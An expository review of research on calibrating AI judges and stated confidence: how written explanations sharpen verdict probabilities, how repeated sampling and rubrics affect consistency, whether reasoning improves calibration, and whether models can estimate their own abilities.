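Suppose a judge that gives no explanation assigns a probability of 0.60 to "True" for each of many answers, and 60% of them are right. The judge is perfectly calibrated, although it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and its Brier score is 0.240. Now suppose it writes an explanation before judging each answer. Six in ten explanations favour the answer and raise the probability to 0.98, and the other four lower it to 0.03. The average probability is still 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.60.

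If the explanations carry no information about which answers are right, the Brier score worsens to about 0.457. The increase of 0.217 is exactly the variance of the probability, which is now either 0.98 or 0.03 regardless of whether the answer is right. Accuracy also falls, from 60% to 52%, because accepting answers at random does worse than accepting all of them.

Now suppose the explanations do help, and support the correct verdict for 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, but the Brier score only improves to about 0.229. Nearly all of that score comes from the 24% of verdicts that are confidently wrong. Of the answers the judge rates at 0.98, only 80% are right, and of those it rates at 0.03, 30% are right. If it had reported 0.80 and 0.30 instead, its Brier score would have been 0.180. The explanations made the judge much better at telling right answers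 from wrong ones, but they also made it overconfident, which cancelled most of the gain in its Brier score.

The developer can also have the judge write several explanations and average the probabilities. If the explanations are independent, averaging the probabilities from n of them divides the variance by n. How much this helps depends on whether misleading explanations turn up at random or always for the same answers. The table shows the Brier score in each case.

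| Explanations averaged | No information | Helpful, errors vary between runs | Helpful, errors repeat in every run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.229 |
| 5 | 0.283 | 0.099 | 0.229 |
| 10 | 0.262 | 0.082 | 0.229 |
| No limit | 0.240 | 0.066 | 0.229 |

When errors vary from run to run, every right answer has an 80% chance of a favourable explanation in each run, so the average for right answers settles near 0.79 and the average for wrong ones near 0.32. With five explanations, accuracy rises from 76% to 90%. When errors repeat, the judge always writes a favourable explanation for the same 80% of right answers and never for the other 20%, so further runs add nothing. The two judges look identical after a single run, so distinguishing them requires repeated runs.

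### The verdict follows the explanation

The 0.98 and 0.03 in this example are invented, but real probabilities are often more extreme. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) tested three Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on answering common-sense questions and labeling prompts as safe or unsafe. The models reasoned before deciding, and the researchers drew 64 responses to each question. Depending on the model and task, the final decision had a probability above 0.99 in 95% to 99.9% of the responses, whether or not it was right. Yet the smallest model got only 67% of the common-sense test questions right.

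The researchers then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning it had written for a different question, chosen because it led to a different decision. The model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the decision token just extracts the conclusion from the text before it. Its probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning points to a conclusion rather than how likely the conclusion is to be true. They tested only small models, mostly on answering questions rather than judging answers, but the safety labels are close to a judge's verdicts.

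*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the same obstacle with a judge that had four possible verdicts, including one for conflicting evidence. The researchers wanted to use token probabilities to check whether the judge had come close to choosing that verdict. But the judge wrote its reasoning first, and that reasoning had already determined the verdict by the time the probabilities could be measured. A probability near zero for "conflicting" therefore doesn't show that the judge was never close to choosing it.

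The explanation may still show some of the lost uncertainty. According to *VERDI* (2026), when a judge is wrong, its reasoning often contradicts its verdict, even though the verdict's probability stays near 1. VERDI therefore estimates confidence from the text, by checking whether the intermediate conclusions agree with the verdict, how the evidence is balanced, and whether the passages the judge quotes exist.

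A cruder remedy is to cap the probabilities. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chat model on another model's preferences. In one version, the other model read a conversation, a written principle and two responses, reasoned step by step, and then gave the probability that each response was better. The researchers clamped these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so 98% became 60%. They found that this led to better and more robust behaviour. Without the clamp, the chat model learned to give more extreme responses.

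Clamping leaves the judge's choice unchanged but discards most of its certainty. In the worked example, it would improve the Brier score from 0.229 to 0.208 if the explanations were helpful and from 0.457 to 0.256 if they were not. But it also gives clear and close cases the same 60% confidence. Anthropic's researchers chose the range because it worked in training, so the range is not evidence of how often the judge was right.

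### Does sharpening make a judge less accurate?

Sharpening makes probabilities less informative, so it should do the most harm to methods that use them. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They used GPT-4o and three small open models as judges. The small models were Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained specifically for judging. Each judge compared pairs of responses from RewardBench and MT-Bench, two benchmarks with known human preferences. For MT-Bench, they used only the 1,132 pairs on which all the human raters agreed.

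The judge scored each response from 1 to 9 in separate prompts, scored both in one prompt, or chose the better one. It either wrote a brief explanation before its verdict or gave the verdict immediately. The researchers took each result from both the judge's most likely score or choice (the mode) and the probability-weighted mean. A correct preference counted as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

This table gives accuracy on RewardBench when the judges scored the responses separately:

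| Judge | Mode, with explanation | Mode, without | Mean, with explanation | Mean, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points when responses were compared by the mean of the judge's score distribution, but by only 1.4 points when they were compared by the mode. This is what one would expect if explanations sharpen the distribution. The mean can reflect a slight preference for one response even when both have the same most likely score, and sharpening can remove that information. The mode ignores how the probability is spread, so sharpening affects it less. The mean was more accurate without explanations in 30 of 40 cases,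 which covered two scoring formats, four judges and five sets of pairs (the four RewardBench categories and MT-Bench).

Wang, Zhang and Choi also measured the spread directly, as the standard deviation of the judge's probability distribution over possible scores. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's average spread on RewardBench was 0.103 without explanations and 0.039 with them, or about 0.8 and 0.3 points on the original nine-point scale. They report the spread for GPT-4o and Llama in all three formats on both benchmarks, and it was smaller with explanations every time.

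Most of the lost accuracy came from the small models. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation, its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points with the mean and rose by 1.1 with the mode. But the small models relied on explanations when choosing directly between two responses. Without them, Prometheus fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, well below chance, and Llama fell from 74.2% to 68.6% on RewardBench. Comparing two texts at once is harder for a weak judge, so the benefit of reasoning apparently outweighed the loss of uncertainty. Yet Prometheus reached 80.9% on MT-Bench without any explanation when it scored both responses in one prompt. Writing two scores before the comparison seems to have been enough of an intermediate step.

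When GPT-4o chose between responses, its squared error (the Brier score, for these yes-or-no labels) was always lowest without explanations. Explanations also made severe position bias, where the order of the responses decides the verdict, more common. GPT-4o also did worse with intermediate reasoning when it ranked several responses at once. On MT-Bench, its most likely ranking was 86.8% accurate when it wrote the list directly and 83.7% when it first compared every pair.

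These results don't show that explaining is generally worse than not explaining. Each judge wrote only one explanation per prompt, choosing the most likely token at every step. The measured spread is therefore that of P(*v* | *x*, *e*) for one explanation, and the judge's spread across all its possible explanations could have been much wider. In effect, the experiment compared a full distribution with a single draw from another. The researchers did not average over several explanations and tried only one explanation prompt per format, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from taking one draw and how much from the explanations themselves.

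### How often do judges contradict themselves?

Most users never see token probabilities and record only the written verdict. For them, sharpening alone doesn't change how often each verdict appears. The judge in the worked example puts 0.60 on "True" when it doesn't explain, so at temperature one it writes "True" in 60% of runs. When it explains first, the probability still averages 0.60 across explanations, so it writes "True" just as often. The explanation has only moved the randomness from the verdict token to the text before it. A developer who reads the token probability does see a difference, because it was 0.60 in every run and is now sometimes 0.98 and sometimes 0.03.

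Experiments give mixed results on whether asking for reasons makes written replies more or less variable. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn expressions such as "very unlikely" into numbers from 0 to 100. Each model answered ten times per expression with only a number and ten times with a number and a reason. Asking for a reason usually made a model's numbers vary less, but it made different models disagree more.

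There were several exceptions. For "impossible", GPT-5.4 nano gave numbers near zero in some runs, 50 in others and 90 in at least one. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b once rated "almost certain" at 1, because it had assessed how likely anyone was to type the exact text of the prompt. Several stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, varied much more on "possible", which people also interpret very differently. Petridis and colleagues suggest that explaining brought out these different interpretations. But their prompt asked for the number before the reason, so the change must have come from the request for an explanation, or from reasoning the models did before replying.

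Other researchers have measured how often judges change their verdict when nothing else changes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature one. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict on that pair. The rate varied widely between pairs. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least eight pairs, but on another eight, more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the majority.

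Yagubyan chose answers of similar quality, which makes disagreement more likely than in ordinary use. The order of the two answers also varied at random between runs, and for most pairs the order significantly affected the verdict. Some of the 13.6% is therefore due to position bias rather than random variation in what the judge wrote.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested whether a temperature of zero removes the variation, using four judges on Google's cloud service. Each judge wrote an explanation before its verdict, and the answers always appeared in the same order. Each judge repeated thousands of comparisons ten times. The table shows how often two runs of the same comparison disagreed.

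| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Ayyagari suspects that verdicts vary because of how cloud services run models. They process many requests together, and the grouping can change how the computer rounds its numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model writes. When a judge explains before giving its verdict, one changed word can alter the rest of the explanation. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which reviews several such measurements, cites some support from Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, who found in 2024 that open models they ran on their own machines did not vary at all at temperature zero but varied substantially above it. But Ayyagari did not test the same judges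 without explanations, so we don't know how much the explanations contribute to the variation.

The changes in verdict were concentrated in a few comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, any two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, and half of these comparisons split 7–3 or more evenly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern with Jev, a decision model that gives the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five runs on one dataset, Jev changed its verdict at least once on about 3% of cases, and its average probability in each of those cases was between 0.4 and 0.6. In a small check in the same study, a language model judge called Luna gave the same verdict on both runs in 71 of 82 cases.

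Random changes in single verdicts largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons, so they matter less for comparing models than for deciding whether to release one particular answer. In Ayyagari's study, every candidate model that beat the reference model in one run did so in all ten, whichever judge was used. The order of the candidates was less stable. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed between more than half of all pairs of runs.

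### When averaging helps

Repeated runs are most useful for close calls, which cause most of the variation. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, and 15 runs for the least stable pairs. But the 50-run verdict still comes from the same judge, so matching it doesn't show that the verdict is correct.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) shows this distinction in essay scoring. The researchers also ran 11 of the judges at temperature zero, and found that their choice of a temperature of 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between those judges' repeated scores. But changing the temperature hardly moved the average scores, and most judges gave reliable scores without repetition. The problem was that each judge was too harsh or too lenient in its own way, and the study concludes that repeated scoring only makes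 a biased estimate more precise.

A judge can even be consistent because it is biased. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges at temperature zero, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most repeatable, with a reliability above 0.95 out of 1. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would favour each position half the time. But Qwen favoured one position in 69% of its verdicts, and Gemini did so in about 63%. A judge that always chose the first answer would agree with itself perfectly, and averaging its verdicts would change nothing.

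Still, repetition improves accuracy when the judge's errors vary between runs. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three judges assessed the same 200 proofs several times. Two of them, GPT-OSS and Gemma, tended to accept too many. Counting a proof as accepted only if three runs of the same judge all accepted it raised agreement with the reference verdicts from 0.851 to 0.888 for GPT-OSS and from 0.810 to 0.849 for Gemma. DeepSeek, which didn't lean towards accepting, did no better under this rule than in its best single run. Requiring three acceptances also makes a judge stricter, so the gain comes from correcting leniency as well as from removing chance errors.

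Averaging should also restore some of the uncertainty that a single explanation removes. If seven of ten explanations end in "True", the developer can use 0.7 as the judge's confidence. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Calibrating LLM Judges* with six judges based on Llama and Qwen models. Each judge gave ten verdicts, reasoning before each one. On pairs where one response was objectively correct, the expected calibration error still ranged from 0.11 to 0.26. On another benchmark, confidence calculated this way was too high for a Llama judge and too low for a Qwen judge, so no single adjustment would fix both.

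If a judge repeats its errors, we would expect its vote share to be overconfident. If all ten explanations contain the same mistake, the vote is unanimous and the confidence is 1.0. This is likely when the judge lacks a fact or misreads the question, because every new explanation starts from the same problem. Sampling more explanations removes only the uncertainty about which explanation the judge happens to write.

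### Writing a rubric first

Verdicts can also vary because the judge changes its standards. One explanation may praise an answer for being thorough, and the next may criticise a similar answer for being too long. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* calls this situational preference and tests a simple remedy. The judge writes a rubric listing what a good answer to the question should contain, then uses the same rubric for every pair of answers to that question.

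The researchers measured two kinds of inconsistency. For each pair of answers, they checked whether the judge kept the same preference when they swapped the order. They also had the judge compare all the pairs among six answers, and counted how many preferences would have to change to form a coherent ranking. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking can fit all three preferences. On a set of hard comparisons, where one model had written all six answers, writing a rubric first reduced contradictions between the two orders by 16.1% and incoherent preferences by 11.0%.

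These are relative reductions from a high starting point. Without the rubric, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 judges, gave contradictory verdicts on 25% of the hard pairs after the two answers were reordered, and GPT-5-Chat did so on 44%. The judges ran at their default temperatures, so these figures combine position bias with random variation. Twenty graduate students who judged a sample of the hard pairs disagreed on 33%. A different person saw each order, so that figure measures disagreement between people rather than how often one person's verdict changed.

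In the sampling formula, a shared rubric holds one part of the explanation constant across comparisons. This makes the verdicts more consistent with each other, but the rubric is still a single sample. If it leaves out something important, the judge will make the same error in every comparison. If the judge writes a different rubric in the next run, it may produce verdicts that are just as consistent but rank the answers differently.

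## Does reasoning in words make a model's stated confidence better calibrated?

Reasoning before stating confidence can change both a model's answer and its confidence, so calibration can get better or worse. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right and states an average confidence of 85%. If reasoning raises its accuracy to 75% and its average confidence to 90%, its overconfidence falls from 25 percentage points to 15. If accuracy rises only to 62% and confidence still rises to 90%, its overconfidence grows to 28 points.

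In most of these experiments, the model answers a question and states its confidence in the same reply, so its reasoning is about the question and not specifically about whether its answer is right.

### Early results

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems, either as a percentage or as a phrase such as "high confidence". The results were promising, but the researchers warned of overfitting to the training data, as Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth note in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025).

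In 2023, two teams studied how well models state their confidence when a prompt simply asks for it. Tian and colleagues found that on some tasks, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues found that models tended to be overconfident. The teams also tried more elaborate prompts that researchers still use, such as asking for several guesses with a confidence for each, or for a confidence at each reasoning step.

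Later researchers disagree about what this early work showed about chain of thought. *Improving Large Language Model Confidence Estimates using Extractive Rationales for Classification* (dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson, 2025) reports that Tian's team found that it did not improve calibration, and that Xiong's found that models were prone to overconfidence when they wrote free-text explanations. But *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which chain-of-thought prompts made ordinary models better calibrated.

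### Reasoning that considers alternatives

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the long chains of thought reasoning models write make their stated confidence clearly better calibrated. The study compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model worked out an answer, assessed its confidence step by step and then chose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). The ordinary models also had to reason step by step, so the experiment compares two kinds of reasoning, rather than reasoning with no reasoning.

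In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model had a lower calibration error, a lower Brier score and a higher AUROC than its ordinary counterpart. Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of this. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 got 57% right and its ordinary counterpart, GLM-4, got 64%, but GLM-Z1 still had a lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

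The three exceptions were all in AUROC scores on multiple-choice questions, where the format can reveal an error. The ordinary models usually stated 95% confidence. When the answer they had worked out was not among the options, they picked the closest one and lowered their confidence to 85%. This drop ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, although 85% was still much too high.

The reasoning models were also poorly calibrated on the hardest questions. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions, their best Brier score was 0.275, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always stating 50% confidence.

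Yoon and colleagues tested which part of the chain of thought mattered by editing the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and having it state its answer and confidence again. In one version, they cut the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, it removed every alternative and change of direction, leaving only the reasoning that directly supported the final answer.

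| Chain of thought | TriviaQA: calibration error | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: calibration error | NonambigQA: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without assessing confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedging phrases | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

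Removing the alternatives hurt calibration the most. The calibration error rose to about the same level as with no reasoning, although accuracy hardly changed. The model was too confident, but it still ranked its answers better than it did without reasoning.

Removing hedging phrases raised AUROC on TriviaQA but made calibration worse. Without them, the model almost always stated a confidence of 95% or 65%, and its answers were mostly right at 95% but mostly wrong at 65%. Reasoning explicitly about confidence made little difference, but considering other possible answers to the question helped.

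Yoon and colleagues stopped reasoning models and ordinary models at ten evenly spaced points in their chains of thought, as well as before they began, and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they went on. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had reasoned at all. This may explain why the early studies found so little benefit from ordinary explanations, which often argue briefly for one answer and so give the model more reasons to be confident but few reasons to doubt.

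Adding three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning to the prompt improved the calibration of all three ordinary models tested, on both sets of factual questions. GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. AUROC improved in every case, so the models had not just lowered all their confidences by the same amount.

However, calibration did not reliably improve when the researchers made the model reason for longer by adding "Wait," to the end of a finished chain of thought.

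### Confidence from agreement between answers

Agreement among repeated samples can be used to measure confidence in answers as well as in verdicts. Suppose that out of ten answers, five are A, four are B and one is C. The most common answer, A, gets a confidence of 0.5. It would also get 0.5 if the other five answers were all different, even though its lead would then be much larger. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, therefore also tried subtracting the share of the second most common answer from the share of the first, which gives 0.1 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Another of their measures uses entropy, which depends on how evenly the answers are spread.

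They drew 40 answers per question from 11 models on nine sets of reasoning problems. For GPT-4, the agreement measures had Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.114 to 0.119, compared with 0.154 when the model stated its confidence as a phrase and 0.181 when it stated a percentage. Drawing 40 answers takes a lot of compute, but three to five were enough for a notable improvement.

Lyu and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for only the answer with four that asked for reasoning first, in plain language, as code or as a series of smaller questions. Reasoning improved the Brier scores of the three OpenAI models, the two larger Llama models and both Mistral models, but not those of the smallest Llama model or the three versions of OLMo. Reasoning apparently helps only if the model can reason well enough.

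However, better Brier scores don't necessarily mean better calibration. Reasoning usually makes large models more accurate on problems like these, and a model that gives the same right answer 40 times gets a perfect score. So some of the gain may come from better answers rather than from confidence that better distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measured calibration error directly in models that answer questions about images. In most cases, reasoning worsened the calibration of MSP, a confidence measure calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to its output. This fits the sharpening described earlier. But reasoning improved the calibration of a second measure, agreement between answers, in all 16 comparisons. Agreement was the best-calibrated measure in 13 of 16 cases with reasoning, replacing MSP, which was best in 13 of 16 without it.

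The same reasoning can thus make a model look better or worse calibrated, depending on how the researcher measures confidence.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers can't reveal an error that the model makes every time, and training the model to state its confidence may not solve this problem either. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions similar to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. On other subjects, they mostly tracked how concentrated the model's answers were on one option. A model trained this way has learned to estimate how much its answers would agree without generating them repeatedly, but on an unfamiliar subject it would still be confident about a mistake it makes consistently.

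### Does longer reasoning make overconfidence worse?

Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five question sets. The models usually stated a confidence above 85%, even when they were wrong. If a model states nearly the same confidence on every question, its calibration depends mostly on how hard the questions are. For Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the five sets was −1. The model looked well calibrated on easy questions only because it got most of them right.

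The researchers then had two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, answer at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Calibration improved on average across the five sets, although the researchers write in their abstract that reasoning models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning. The effect depended on whether the extra reasoning led to better answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that a model can work out by thinking longer, accuracy rose by 10.8 percentage points from low to high effort and the calibration error fell by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts that a model can't work out if it never learned them, accuracy rose only slightly and the calibration error grew by much more.

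The evidence for growing overconfidence comes partly from questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. On these, the calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Since accuracy on these questions is zero, the calibration error equals the model's average confidence. Confidence may have risen just as much on questions the model always got right, where a rise would be an improvement. Mei and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would show whether longer reasoning made the two groups harder to tell apart by confidence.

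Lacombe and colleagues also found growing overconfidence on a different kind of task. They gave models 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked whether the scientists' confidence in each was low, medium, high or very high. As Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, its estimates of the scientists' confidence went from 6% too high to 21% too high. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a little reasoning, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576 tokens.

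*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that extended reasoning worsens calibration. But Gemini was predicting a label that experts had assigned, not reporting confidence in its own answer. Its predictions could be too high on average even if it would have correctly rated them as unreliable.

Lacombe and colleagues also found that letting Gemini search the internet raised accuracy to 88%, and concluded that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. That may be true, but the reports print the confidence level in brackets after each statement, so a search that found the original sentence would also have found the answer.

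Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that longer reasoning might cause overconfidence because a model settles on an answer early and the rest of its reasoning tends to support that answer. In their account, each supporting argument raises the model's confidence without changing its chance of being right.

However, their experiment doesn't support this. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, 47 trick questions at four reasoning lengths. As the reasoning grew longer, the calibration error fell from 0.104 to 0.050 and then to 0.015, although their theory predicts that it will eventually rise. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length. The two results can't both be right for the same answers, because the calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

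There is reasonable evidence that extra reasoning increases confidence more than accuracy when the model lacks the knowledge to answer, but little evidence that it worsens calibration in general. None of these experiments on reasoning length used a model as strong as those of late 2026.

Mei and colleagues also tested something closer to self-critique. They gave the reasoning and answer to a fresh copy of the same model, which had to state a new confidence without changing the answer. When neutrally prompted to reason about its uncertainty, the copy tended to be more confident than the original. When prompted to find flaws in the reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became less overconfident, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

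Asking a model for flaws may lower its confidence in everything, which helps if the model was overconfident. A result on StrategyQA, an easier set of questions, suggests this: the version of the prompt that also hid the earlier confidence slightly increased the average calibration error. To show that the critique found real errors, a study would have to find that the model's confidence fell more for wrong answers than for right ones.

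### Quoting the evidence

Free-text reasoning can include claims the model made up, and these can raise its confidence as much as true ones. Dela Cruz and colleagues therefore had models quote the words in the input that supported their answer. The models sorted 3,000 tweets about disasters into five categories, such as rescue and donation efforts or expressions of sympathy. They gave the quotation either before or after choosing a category, and stated their confidence either in the same reply or in response to a second prompt that included the quotation.

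The table shows the calibration error for two of the four models.

| Model and request for confidence | Category only | Quote, then category | Category, then quote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini, same reply | 0.063 | 0.036 | 0.050 |
| GPT-4o mini, second prompt | 0.069 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, same reply | 0.075 | 0.065 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second prompt | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.046 |

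Quoting lowered the error in every case, and it made no consistent difference whether the quotation came before or after the category. A quotation written after the category can still affect the confidence if the model states the confidence later. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose at most from 88.4% to 89.6%, so better answers explain little of the drop in error.

The researchers also replaced GPT-4o mini's quotations before asking for its confidence. When the model had quoted first, its calibration error was 0.035, compared with 0.069 with no quotation. Replacing the quotation with random phrases from outside it raised the error to 0.074. Replacing it with quotations the model had selected for a different task, some of which overlapped with the originals, raised the error to 0.048. The content of the quotation therefore mattered, and a few extra words before the confidence were not enough to lower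 the error.

But dela Cruz and colleagues did not test free-text explanations on the same tweets, because they read earlier studies as showing that chain of thought doesn't help. Their experiment therefore shows that quoting is better than giving no reasons, but doesn't compare quoting with explaining. Quoting also suits only tasks where a few words of the input settle the answer. The researchers left out two categories, "other relevant information" and "not humanitarian", partly because the models tended to quote the entire tweet. For a mathematical proof or a question about an unfamiliar fact, there may be nothing useful to quote.

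### Do models know what they can do?

A model's confidence in a particular answer differs from its estimate of its own abilities. When estimating its abilities, the model has no answer to check and can use only the task description and whatever it has learned about itself.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks before attempting it. All the models overestimated their success, although most models' estimates distinguished easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its estimate.

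To see whether reasoning helps, Barkan and colleagues used longer tasks in which a model had to fix a problem in real software and could use tools, such as running code, up to 70 times. After each use, the model estimated its chance of eventual success. The researchers expected reasoning models to give better estimates, but they did no better than ordinary models, and some did worse. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose even on tasks they went on to fail, though more slowly than on tasks they went on to solve. Several Sonnet models distinguished success from failure much better after submitting a solution and reflecting on it, which suggests that reviewing finished work is easier than predicting how unfinished work will turn out.

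In another test, a model was offered nine programming jobs in a row and could accept or decline each one, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose jobs so that the model could solve about half of them, and told it the result of each job it accepted. All the models remained overconfident, but the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from failure to decline more jobs and earned more. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, so their losses came mainly from overestimating those chances.

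Newer models are sometimes underconfident. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on 2,226 facts about the US economy, such as stock prices and interest-rate decisions, and most frontier models understated their knowledge. GPT-5 answered 76% of the questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the answers. It was right about 61% of the facts it said it didn't know. If these figures all describe the same set of facts, nearly everything it claimed to know was correct, so its claims were informative but far too cautious. Nie also told models to answer as if it were an earlier date, and most of their claims to know the answer disappeared, while their accuracy stayed the same.

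*LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found a similar problem when models estimated their general ability. In a short experiment in December 2026, Variengien asked models to estimate their scores on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Recent models underestimated their scores. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, and Haiku 5.5, one of its smaller models, gave similar estimates. The models also couldn't identify their own version without a system prompt that stated it.

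Variengien then gave the models internet access and let them write and run code to test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came from a model learning how recent its training data was and concluding that it must be a newer model, rather than from seeing what it could do. He suggests that models learn about their abilities mainly from texts about earlier, weaker AI systems. This would explain why they can be overconfident about a particular programming task and still underestimate their general ability. A question about general ability gives them no specific task to judge, so they would rely on what people have written about AI.

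A model may have useful information about its own abilities even if it describes them poorly. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tests whether models can use their confidence to make better choices, an approach borrowed from animal research that avoids asking models about themselves. Frontier models released since early 2024 showed increasingly strong evidence of this ability on factual and reasoning questions. A model's confidence signal may therefore be better than the number it gives when asked how confident it is.

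## Can models put into words the flaws they detect?

A low P(True) indicates that something is probably wrong with an answer, but it doesn't show where the flaw is. Someone checking or repairing the answer needs to know that. If a model can often detect that an answer is bad but can't describe the flaw, its critiques will understate what it has detected.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to measure this difference in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Their models summarised one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. In one example, a model gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected this to a video game.

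Human contractors wrote summaries, judged whether other summaries had flaws, described the flaws, and rated and used model-written critiques. The researchers trained each of five models on all these tasks together. Each model could therefore write a summary, judge it and criticise it, and what it learned about flaws from one task should have been available for the others. Its judgment was a critiqueability score, the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer had flaws. This is roughly the reverse of P(True), but from a model trained to make this judgment.

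Contractors who saw eight critiques from the best model found about 50% more flaws in a summary than contractors who worked alone. Some of these extra flaws might have been false criticisms that the contractors accepted, so the researchers also used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Contractors found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when the contractors had help and 73% when they did not, so the help did not noticeably lower the contractors' standards.

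Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault, but people rated their self-critiques as helpful more often than those of smaller models. These results don't show whether the models described every flaw they detected.

### Three abilities on one scale

To compare detecting flaws with describing them, Saunders and colleagues used each ability to choose between two answers to the same question:

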